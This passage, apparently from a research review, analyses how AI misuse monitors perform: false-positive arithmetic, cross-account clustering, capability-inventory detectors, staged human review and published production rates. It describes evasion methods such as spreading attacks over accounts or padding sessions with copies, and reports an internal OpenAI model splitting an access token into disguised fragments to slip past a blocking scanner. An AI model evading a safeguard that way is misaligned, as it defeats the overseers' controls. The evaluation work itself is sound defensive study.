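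Small groups like these can dominate the false-positive rate when harm is rare. Suppose one benign trace in 1,000 is authorised security testing, and a monitor flags half of those and no other benign traces. Its false-positive rate would be 0.05%, more than five times the 0.009% calculated earlier. If one trace in 10,000 is harmful and recall is 90%, precision would be only about 15%. A random sample of 500 benign traces would more likely than not contain no security testing, and the monitor would then appear to have no false positives. Developers therefore need to collect such traces deliberately, report the false-positive rate for each group, and weight those rates by each group's share of real traffic to estimate the overall rate.

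## Detecting harm spread over sessions and accounts

The tests in the previous section gave the monitor one trace at a time. A monitor of live traffic must first group sessions, because a campaign may be spread over twenty sessions of one account or over twenty accounts. The grouping method also determines which benign users are grouped together.

### Three ways to group

Grouping by account is the simplest option, but an attacker can get a clean record by opening a new account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that switching accounts requires effort and payment details, and may itself look abnormal. These obstacles may be small, though. *Scalable Similarity Joins of Tokenized Strings* (2019) describes attackers who run many accounts at once and keep the abuse from each one low, and cites research on a market where abusers buy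 thousands of fake accounts. Accounts also don't always correspond to people. If a software company sends all its customers' requests through one account, a monitor will treat the work of thousands of unrelated people as one user's history.

A monitor can instead group accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest these identifiers because they are harder to spread across accounts than user names, but leave testing them to future work. Benign users may also share these identifiers, as when thousands of students use one university network address or a whole department uses one company card. A false alert on such a group puts everyone in it under suspicion, so a single false positive counted by network could be thousands when counted by account.

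The third option is to group conversations with similar content, as Anthropic's Clio system does. *Clio* (2024) describes a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse. But Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that Clio's developers published no quantitative evaluation, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how many suspicious-looking clusters turned out to be innocent.

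Many matches between accounts are probably innocent. Thousands of programmers ask for help with the same error message, and thirty students may submit the same security exercise on the same evening. People also copy prompts from each other. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostile and manipulative messages to chatbots, found that 37.4% of flagged messages exactly duplicated an earlier flagged one. Attempts to override a model's safety rules produced 6,403 flags but only 2,199 distinct texts. Some of the copies may come from one persistent user, but unconnected people using a template that circulates online would produce the same pattern.

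Sometimes no amount of behavioural detail can separate harmful activity from benign activity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on unauthorised AI agents on company computers, includes a test in which an agent and a harmless program run the same script with the same pattern of connections and differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that doesn't use that difference has to flag both or miss both. Similarly, a monitor that records only commands can't distinguish thirty students from one attacker running the same commands through thirty accounts. It needs outside information, such as which accounts belong to a course.

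### The stateful online monitor

The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues, described in the first section, groups requests with similar content. It assigns each request to the existing cluster whose centre c<sub>j</sub> has the largest inner product ⟨e, c<sub>j</sub>⟩ with the request's embedding e. A second language model reviews the request if the sum of the k highest suspicion scores in that cluster reaches a threshold.

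Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so the monitor can work in real time. It adds almost no delay to about 99% of the traffic.

The harmful traffic in the tests came from 50 hacking tasks that an agent had spread over separate conversations. Brown and colleagues hid these among 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations from public collections of coding-agent and web-chat traces. The standard monitor in the comparison uses the same language model but reads one conversation at a time. At the 100-fold ratio, their example has 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 benign ones. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that these 272 conversations make up the 50 tasks.

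| Benign per harmful conversation | Monitor | Campaign recall | False-positive rate per conversation | Benign conversations refused | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% | 64 to 84 | 41 to 44 |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 74 | 38 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 | 33 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 400 | 28 |
| 100 | Clustering, lower thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% | 1,170 | 43 |
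| 100 | Standard, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% | 2,451 | 43 |

In each row, recall is measured over campaigns and the false-positive rate over conversations, so comparing them directly can make the monitor look better than it is. A recall of 65.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.47% mean that the monitor caught about 33 campaigns and wrongly refused about 400 conversations, or about 12 per caught campaign. The precision per refused conversation depends on how many harmful conversations the monitor refused within each caught campaign. Simple arithmetic gives a precision of about 8% if it refused one in each, and about 31% if it refused all of them and the caught campaigns were of average size.

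Even the larger background is favorable to the monitor, since about 1% of the conversations are harmful. At one harmful conversation in 10,000, the same rates would mean about 1,200 wrongful refusals for each campaign caught. The real number would probably be higher, because these rates depend on the background. With 10 benign conversations per harmful one, the clustering monitor could catch about 85% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. With 100, the false-positive rate at the same recall was 4.30%. For a monitor that judges each account separately, one can measure recall and the false-positive rate once and then calculate precision for any base rate. This doesn't work for a clustering monitor, because benign requests enter the clusters and change their scores. The sum of the k highest scores tends to rise as a cluster fills with ordinary traffic, as the earlier comparison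 of combining rules showed for long traces.

Clustering improved on the standard monitor by more than the first four rows suggest. At 85% recall, it refused about half as many benign conversations. It also refused harmful steps sooner. With the lower thresholds, 99% of campaigns got at most 25.4 harmful steps before the first refusal, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught only 68.3% of campaigns. But 50 campaigns is a small sample. Catching 33 of them is compatible with a true recall of about 52% to 78% (95% confidence), and repeating the test five times with new benign traffic doesn't make the campaigns more varied. The count of 33 is approximate because 65.8% doesn't give a whole number of campaigns out of either 50 or the 250 in five runs.

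The standard monitor's 55% detection rate also means that more than half of the campaigns contained a conversation that looked suspicious by itself. In another test, on difficult tasks, Brown and colleagues found that such a monitor caught only 20% of the distributed attacks, so the amount of visible evidence apparently varies a lot with the set-up.

This monitor could mistake security students for attackers. The harmful traffic in its test consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice system, and the test policy forbids them. Brown and colleagues say these exercises are only a stand-in for real attacks, but security courses use the same kind. Under the second model's instructions, offensive steps repeated across sessions count as strong evidence of misuse, and repetition within one session counts as weaker evidence. A class working on one exercise would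 produce the stronger kind of evidence. The instructions do warn that the policy may block legitimate defensive work, and they tell the model not to refuse merely because a prompt mentions such exercises. Whether this is enough to protect a class is unknown, because the benign traffic wasn't designed to include one.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months. It caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) that tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 that split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary attempts to get around the safety rules more often as related attempts accumulated, because testers reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. These results include no benign sessions, so they measure only recall. The testers also found that parts of one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which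 delayed the review. The final version therefore assigns each request to several related clusters. This should improve recall, but it also gives a benign request more chances to be grouped with suspicious material from other users.

### Magnet and its capability lists

Isak and Dressman group by account and look for what a user has obtained, whatever the user claims to want. Their detector, Magnet, relies on a list C of capabilities that experts have written in advance and sorted by type of attack. For phishing, the list might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. After each session j, a language model reads only the agent's outputs and returns a row of zeros and ones, v<sub>j</sub>, with a one for each capability in the list that the session produced. The account's inventory is the union of these rows:

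V = v<sub>1</sub> OR v<sub>2</sub> OR … OR v<sub>m</sub>.

An alert fires when V contains at least k of the n capabilities that some attack requires. Reviewers can see which of those capabilities V contains, but they could not learn this from a single suspicion score.

Ignoring the user's stated purpose can help catch attackers, but it can also cause false positives. Isak and Dressman reason that an attacker can easily invent an innocent purpose but can't easily disguise a working login page. However, a truthful explanation often clears a benign user. A web developer who builds a login form, writes a password-reset email and sets up hosting has all three of the example capabilities after an ordinary week.

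They tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, each representing one user's sessions, and reported a recall of 75.0% and an F1 of 84.0%. These two figures determine the precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.84 × 0.75 / (1.50 − 0.84) ≈ 95%.

The set is described as balanced. If that means 168 harmful and 168 benign scenarios, Magnet caught 126 attacks and raised six false alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.6% per scenario. The last three columns assume this split, which also reproduces the published figures for the two detectors in the comparison. One judges each session separately, and the other selects the 20 messages from all sessions that most resemble known attacks and judges them together.

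| Detector | Recall | Precision in the test | False alarms | False-positive rate per scenario | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 of 168 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 20 selected messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 of 168 | 4.2% | 0.17% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95% | 6 of 168 | 3.6% | 0.21% |

If one account in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 480 of Magnet's alerts would be correct. Six false alarms are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The test supports reading sessions together, because recall rose from 44.6% to over 70%. But it doesn't show that Magnet is better than the 20-message detector, which caught only five fewer attacks.

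The benign half of the set combines conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with failed attack attempts. A failed attempt may still have produced a few of the listed capabilities, and flagging it would count as a false alarm even though the user was attempting an attack. So the rate for ordinary chat users may be below 3.6%. The rate could well be higher for people who use agents to build websites or run servers.

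Isak and Dressman also tested whether repeated material could hide an attack. When they copied the messages of one session up to 25 times, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because copies filled its 20 message slots. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, with a low of 62%. Repeating messages can't remove a capability from a union, so Magnet's losses must come from the model that reads the sessions, perhaps because the copies made one session much longer.

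### Why stored evidence has to expire

Magnet keeps every capability permanently, so it has the weakness of union rules described earlier: benign users also collect the components of an attack over time. Suppose an attack requires five capabilities, an alert fires at three, and a benign user obtains each one by chance in 2% of months, independently. After T months, the probability of having any particular capability is

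p = 1 − 0.98<sup>T</sup>,

and the probability of an alert is that of at least three successes in five trials with probability p. The 2% is invented, and the table is calculated from it.

| Account-months pooled (T) | Chance of having a given capability | Benign inventories that trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.19% |
| 12 | 22% | 7.0% |
| 36 | 52% | 53% |

A monitor that appears to perform very well in its first month would have flagged more than half of the benign customers who stayed for three years. The same numbers apply to shared identifiers, because pooling 36 accounts on an office network for one month has the same effect as tracking one account for 36 months. In reality, a web developer would accumulate the capabilities quickly and a novelist perhaps never, so the curve would rise faster at first and then level off. Isak and Dressman added benign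 sessions to attack scenarios, which barely affected the results, but they did not test long benign histories, where this problem would appear.

One remedy is to count each capability only for a fixed period after it last appeared. With a three-month limit, 0.19% of benign accounts would be above the threshold at any given time, regardless of their age. Over three years, about 2% to 6% would cross it at least once (arithmetic), compared with 53% without expiry.

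Expiry also discards evidence against real attackers. A phishing page saved in January still works in July, and an attacker who spreads the work over six months would escape a three-month limit. Evidence that is rare among benign users is therefore worth keeping for longer. A capability that benign users obtain in only 0.1% of months would be present in 3.5% of their accounts after three years, so keeping it on record would add few false positives. Raising the threshold for older accounts is less effective. Even if an alert required all five capabilities, 3.7% of the three-year-old accounts in the example would trigger it.

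Brown and colleagues encountered the problem during the two months of attacks on their monitor, when ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters for too long and caused a high false-positive rate. They responded by removing duplicates and showing the second model only the most suspicious examples. This limits the amount of old material the model reads but not its age, and the published algorithm has no step that deletes old entries. An ambiguous request with a high score could therefore count against new users in its cluster for as long as the cluster exists.

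### Benign histories that resemble attacks

Few tests include benign histories designed to look suspicious. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, which has 26 attack scenarios, 14 ordinary benign ones and 14 "hard" benign ones. In each scenario, an agent has a stated role, such as customer support, and a list of things it must not do. The hard benign scenarios imitate the outline of an attack. In one type, a long series of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. In the other, parallel agents receive half-instructions that look coordinated when read together.

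Azarafrooz compared three ways of presenting a scenario to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model either read each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session looked bad, read the full log, or read only 50 messages that a separate program had selected. A second version of the benchmark rewords the attack sessions so that each looks more innocent on its own, but keeps the same benign scenarios.

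| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary benign flagged | Hard benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Most of the false alarms came from the hard scenarios, which were benign but resembled attacks. Given the full log, the model flagged half of these scenarios, and a test without them would have shown no false alarms. Giving the model only 50 selected messages reduced these errors and caught more attacks. The full log took up at most 15% of the model's context window, so the model apparently failed to keep track of the relevant messages among the benign ones.

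The single-session results illustrate the any-flag rule. A benign scenario has about 17 sessions on average, so flagging 3 of 14 ordinary ones works out to a false-positive rate of only about 1.4% per session, if errors are independent. The 9 hard scenarios are puzzling because a model that reads one session at a time can't see a pattern across sessions, so it must have flagged something in individual sessions. Azarafrooz says in one place that the requests in these scenarios stay within the agent's permitted role, and in another that the role's policy forbids the actions they probe, so some of the "false" alarms may be defensible.

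With 14 scenarios of each kind, the rates are very rough. Zero false alarms in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every number as directional. In the benchmark, "precision" means one minus the false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate. This figure is 89% for the 50 selected messages. If one history in 10,000 were harmful and benign histories were the same half-and-half mixture, the share of correct alerts works out to about 0.09%. Hard cases are surely less common in real traffic than in this mixture, but nobody has measured how common they are.

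The 2025 benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues matches its benign and harmful users by subject, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising biology. Both groups send small questions derived from larger problems, but the harmful users' problems involve dangerous biology or hacking that safety-trained models refuse to help with, while the models readily answer the benign users' problems. The benchmark's detector keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained for the task, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

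An AUC of 0.86 is still far below what detecting rare harm requires. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, recall would be about 21% at a false-positive rate of 1% per user, and about 1% at a rate of 0.009% (calculated).

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also publish a table of precision and "FPR", with FPR between 81% and 88% for the user-level detector. The two numbers add up to 100% in every row, so this "FPR" is the share of alerts that are false, not the share of benign users who are flagged. Calculating the true false-positive rate would require the share of harmful users, which the table doesn't give.

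In the same table, the user-level detector appears much more precise than the single-prompt detector when harmful prompts are rare. At 90% recall, with one harmful prompt in 400, precision is 18.4% for the user-level detector and 0.4% for the single-prompt detector. Much of this gap probably arises because the user-level figures are calculated over users and the single-prompt figures over prompts. The single-prompt figures closely follow the share of harmful prompts, which suggests this reading. When a harmful user's dangerous prompts become rarer, the base rate for prompts falls but the number of harmful users stays the same.

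## What happens after an alert fires

If reviewers received every alert from the monitors described so far, they would spend nearly all their time on innocent users. Companies therefore review alerts in stages, much as banks do with triage models. They score all traffic with a method that takes little compute, a stronger model re-examines whatever was flagged, and a person reads the alerts that remain.

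### The arithmetic of staged review

Suppose a company examines 10 million account-weeks (one account over one week), 100 of them harmful. The first score, which takes little compute, has 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account-week. The stronger model sends a reviewer 80% of the harmful accounts it receives and 2% of the benign ones. The reviewer then confirms 90% of the harmful accounts and mistakenly confirms 5% of the benign ones. These rates are invented, and the table is calculated from them. The last two columns show the results if the stronger model sends on 20% of the benign accounts instead of 2%.

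| Accounts remaining | Harmful | Benign | Precision | Benign, shared blind spots | Precision, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the cheap score | 70 | 10,000 | 0.7% | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Passed on by the stronger model | 56 | 200 | 22% | 2,000 | 2.7% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 50 | 10 | 83% | 100 | 33% |

The 2% is the share of false alerts that the stronger model passes on, which is easy to confuse with its false-positive rate on ordinary accounts. A benign account reaches the second stage because something about it resembles misuse. If a penetration tester's commands trigger the first stage, they may well trigger the stronger model too. A model that flags 2% of randomly chosen benign accounts could therefore pass on 20% of those the first stage flagged, so developers need to test it on the first stage's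 false alerts.

If each review takes half an hour, reviewing 256 alerts a week takes about three people working full-time, while reviewing 2,056 takes 26.

Each stage also misses harmful accounts. Only 50 of the original 100 pass all three, and later stages can't recover the 30 that the first stage missed. The company could lower the first threshold, but if this raised that stage's recall to 90% and its false-positive rate to 1%, reviewers would receive 72 harmful accounts and 2,000 benign ones, even without shared blind spots.

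### Production figures from developers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a system that stops people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a tiny classifier that adds very little compute because it uses numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores.

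In December 2025, the team tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means a system records its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of the escalated queries.

The 0.05% includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the false-positive rate per query. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 20% of its flags would be correct. If errors were independent, a benign user who sends 1,000 queries a month would have up to a 39% chance of at least one refusal that month. Both percentages are calculated from the 0.05% figure.

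Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous generation. But in their own comparison table, the rate is 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a two-stage version without the probe. The new system's main advantages are therefore that it needs little computing power and resists attack, not that it greatly reduces refusals.

The probe's scores agreed less with the language model's than two language models' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models. This is a good argument for building stages that rely on different evidence. But the team measured agreement on attempted attacks, so the result is better evidence of whether both stages miss the same attacks than of whether the same innocent users trigger both.

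*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds, in which the more compute-intensive language model judges only the cases that score between them. This saves computation on the clearest cases, but the language model never checks a benign exchange that scores above the upper threshold.

The coding agent Claude Code has a different kind of staged check. With manual approval, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, a classifier makes this decision from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If the first stage decides to block, the second examines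 the same material and reasons before deciding.

In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of benign calls, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage kept only about 5% of the first stage's false alerts (0.4 ÷ 8.5), although both stages used the same model and almost the same prompt. Careful reasoning can apparently remove most false alerts without new evidence.

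It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% of dangerous actions in real sessions. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30% (95% confidence, calculated). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because file edits can bypass the classifier.

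A false block usually leads to a single retry, because Claude receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks a person. The limit of 20 is a simple aggregate alert and, like any fixed count, is more likely to be reached by chance in longer sessions. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, a benign session of 500 calls would almost never reach the limit. A benign session of 5,000 calls would average 20 false blocks, and about half of such sessions would be stopped.

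OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. It examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 went to review, and Auto-review denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the seven and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

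Seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The denial rate was 0.9% on a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This is a false-positive rate only if the users were right to approve all of those requests. Trębacz and colleagues mention that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of the denials were probably justified.

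These checks evaluate one action at a time, even when they take into account what came before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that checks for harm across a whole session. OpenAI built it after incidents with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime, so the complete token never passed through the scanner.

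OpenAI's new monitor reviews the agent's entire trajectory as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alert was false. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and has since been tuned to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alerts were presumably common enough to be a nuisance. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but OpenAI doesn't publish those counts either.

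| System | Unit | Published rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's weapons classifiers | Query | 0.05% | All flags, right or wrong |
| Claude Code auto mode | Tool call | 0.4% | Benign calls blocked |
| Codex Auto-review | Action that would leave the sandbox | 0.9% | Denials of actions the user had approved |
| Codex Auto-review | Any action | 0.07% | All denials |
| OpenAI's trajectory monitor | Session | None | |

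### ADR at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for monitoring employees' AI agents, mostly coding tools, and reports what the company's analysts concluded about its alerts on whole sessions. The system collects prompts, the agent's reasoning and tool calls from more than 10,000 sessions a day on over 7,200 computers. One language model screens every session and passes uncertain cases to a second, which investigates with access to the source code of the agent's tools, information on known attacks and the company's policies. Analysts then review the sessions the system sends them.

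The analysts labelled 34% of these alerts true positives, 17% "true positives non-malicious" and 49% false positives. Each alert is a session sent to human review, so these are shares of alerts, not false-positive rates. Li and colleagues don't publish the number of alerts. If there were 20 a day, about ten would be false positives, or 0.1% of all sessions.

The middle group came mainly from Uber's own offensive security teams and penetration testers. ADR correctly identified what happened in these sessions, but the people involved were doing their jobs. Precision is 51% if these alerts count as correct and 34% if they do not. The 51% figure fairly measures whether the system recognises attack techniques, but only the 34% figure shows how often an alert leads to a real problem.

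Li and colleagues conclude that the system needs to account for who the user is. A list of authorised testers would remove many of these alerts, but it would also protect an attacker who took over a tester's account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that the exclusions people add to detection rules to suppress false positives accumulate and persist, so it would be safer for each tester's exception to expire when their assignment ends.

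The false positives came largely from sessions with a lot of context, such as those where an agent analysed a large codebase. This is probably the exposure problem again, since a session that touches hundreds of files has many chances to include something suspicious.

ADR had done much better on the team's own benchmark, where it caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alerts on 260 benign tasks, for a precision of 100%. The benchmark did not predict the production result because it had few benign tasks and an unrealistically high share of attacks. If one real session in 1,000 is harmful and recall is the same as in the benchmark, the production precision of 34% corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.13% per session. A system with that rate would still have a 71% chance of raising no false alerts on 260 benign tasks (arithmetic).

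The tasks were different too. GPT-4 wrote some of the benign ones as variations on existing tasks, and these may not have produced the large, messy sessions that caused false alerts at Uber. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same system with the same prompts flagged 3 of 55 benign tasks, or 5.5%. Li and colleagues also argue that many of the production "false positives" were cautious escalations of complex sessions rather than errors in the benchmark's sense, but even if so, an analyst still had to read them.

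In ADR's benchmark, removing the first-stage screening model raised recall from 67% to about 81%, so screening had lost roughly one in six of the attacks that the second model would have caught. But removing it also produced two false alerts on the 260 benign tasks. At 10,000 sessions a day, the same rate would mean about 77 more false alerts daily, while the extra computation would cost only about $70 a day at the benchmark's prices (both figures are calculated). The screening model therefore seems worth having mainly because it spares analysts from reviewing false alerts.

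The most common true positives were passwords and access keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company's network. There were soon too many of these alerts to review by hand, and they often came after the exposure, so Uber added a simple pattern-matching filter that blocks such prompts before they reach the agent. Of the 212 distinct credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. A filter can be this precise because an access key has a recognisable format regardless of who sends it or why, unlike harm that depends on intent or on a combination of steps.

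### How false alerts affect reviewers

In the example at the start of this section, reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful accounts however many false alerts they read. Anthropic's research on permission prompts gives some reason to doubt this assumption. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

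Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewers in the example did as badly as the average tester, they would confirm about 8 of the 56 harmful accounts that reached them, instead of 50.

Professional reviewers would probably do much better than that. The testers wanted to finish a coding task and weren't risking their own codebase, while a reviewer's job is to look for misuse. The study also comes from a company promoting an automated alternative to these prompts. Still, the decline within sessions is worrying if reviewers have to stay alert through hundreds of harmless cases.

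In the same study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116; percentages calculated from the published counts). The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A company that multiplied the two miss rates as if they were independent would therefore overestimate how much human review adds.

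*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) uses a task closer to a security analyst's work. Participants classified simulated intrusion alarms as true or false. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The experiment measured how many real attacks participants recognised, how precise their judgements were and how long they took. The difference in precision between the groups was statistically significant.

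However, an analyst's precision can fall without their judgement getting worse. Suppose an analyst always confirms 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. Even without fatigue, their precision would fall from 80% when half the alarms are false to 39% when 86% are false. To detect fatigue, researchers have to compare how often analysts confirm true alarms and how often they confirm false ones.

Opinions differ on how much harm a high share of false alarms does. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that operators perform worse when true events are rare and false alarms are frequent. But *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. Both could be true if familiarity helps reviewers dismiss ordinary cases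 faster but also makes them more likely to dismiss unusual ones.

Analysts' estimates of false alarms are unreliable. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, a security vendor's guide, quotes an analyst from a 2022 study who said that 99% of alarms were false. According to the study, however, most of these were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected something harmless, as with Uber's penetration testers.

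A company can measure its reviewers' recall by secretly adding known harmful cases to the queue. This would also make harmful cases less rare, which might help reviewers stay attentive. The added cases need to resemble real ones closely, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

### What a false alert costs the person flagged

How much a false alert harms an innocent user depends mostly on the response. A retry may take a minute. A pause at 11 p.m. can waste a night if the user doesn't notice until morning. Suspending a software company that serves its customers through agents also interrupts the work of customers whose activity didn't trigger the alert.

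A limit on the total harm makes these responses comparable. If a company is willing to cost its benign users H hours a week in total, has N benign accounts, and each false alert costs W hours, its false-positive rate per account-week can be at most

f = H / (N × W).

The table applies this to 10 million accounts and an allowance of 10,000 hours a week. The allowance and the times are invented, and the rest is calculated.

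| Response | Time lost per false alert | False alerts allowed per week | Acceptable false-positive rate per account-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries another approach | 1 minute | 600,000 | 6% |
| The session pauses until the user resumes it | 30 minutes | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Suspension for a working week | 40 hours | 250 | 0.0025% |

In the staged example, the first-stage score raises 10,000 false alerts a week, so it could trigger a pause by itself but not a suspension. Suspensions would be acceptable after the stronger model's review if it cuts false alerts to 200 a week, but not if blind spots shared by the two stages leave 2,000. Each response would still have to prevent enough damage to satisfy the expected-cost rule given earlier. An average false-positive rate also doesn't show who is affected, and the same few security testers could lose hours every week.

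A graded response only works if the first step suits the threat. OpenAI's trajectory monitor can let the user decide whether the agent continues because it is designed to catch agents that exceed their instructions, and the user knows what those instructions were. If the user is the suspected attacker, a pause they can dismiss achieves little and reveals that their activity was flagged. A company could instead block only the riskiest tools, or slow the account down, while a person reviews it.

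Appeals reduce the cost of a wrongful suspension, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Let a be the share of wrongly suspended users who appeal and v the share of those appeals that succeed. If a successful appeal ends the suspension after d days and it otherwise lasts D days, the average cost is

W = a × v × d + (1 − a × v) × D.

Suppose, as an invented example, that D is 30 days and d is two. If 90% of wrongly suspended users appeal and 90% of those succeed, the average falls to about 7 days, and the company could accept about four times as many wrongful suspensions for the same total harm as it could without appeals. If only 25% appeal and 80% of those succeed, the average is still 24 days. Few of Anthropic's bans lead to an appeal, so a company should not assume that nearly everyone it wrongly suspends will appeal.

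A successful appeal can't restore a user's privacy once reviewers have read their work. In the staged example, reviewers would read the private work of 200 innocent users a week, or about 10,400 account-weeks a year, and ten times as many with shared blind spots. Storing records reduces every user's privacy, whether or not an alert fires. Uber keeps ADR's records for 13 months and, according to Li and colleagues, removes passwords and other secrets where possible and restricts access to security staff. Deleting records sooner would protect employees better but would make slow campaigns harder to detect. A company can also limit what reviewers see by first showing them only the actions that caused the alert, though they will often need the surrounding work to recognise that a user is innocent.

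## Which financial methods carry over to agent traces

Companies that review alerts in stages already use a method from banking, and some people want them to adopt many more. ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, argues that technology companies should adapt the principles of the US Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to monitor customers and report suspicions, and which it calls a "mature regulatory playbook". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes proposals for AI companies to do customer due diligence, which means checking who their users are and what they want the service for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such checks for companies that rent out computing power. Checks at that level would help identify developers who train large models, but not people who misuse a finished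 agent.

Banks have run aggregate alerts on very large numbers of customers for decades, with limited staff and documented thresholds, so the approach is workable at scale. It is less clear whether it detects much laundering, because most alerts are false, recall is unknown, and even the reports that survive review may be of little use. According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, the regulator Austrac has urged several banks to use AI more carefully when they write suspicious activity reports. Its deputy chief executive said the agency does not want a flood of "low-quality" ones. AI companies could generate low-quality reports just as easily.

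Incentives probably explain part of the low yield. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a consultancy paper on German banks, says regulators may fine a bank that regularly fails to detect suspicious activity. A false alert mostly takes up reviewers' time. A law that punished AI companies only for missed misuse would probably lead them to lower their alert thresholds too. The low yield is therefore a better argument against copying the reporting rules than against copying the statistical methods.

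### How the data differ

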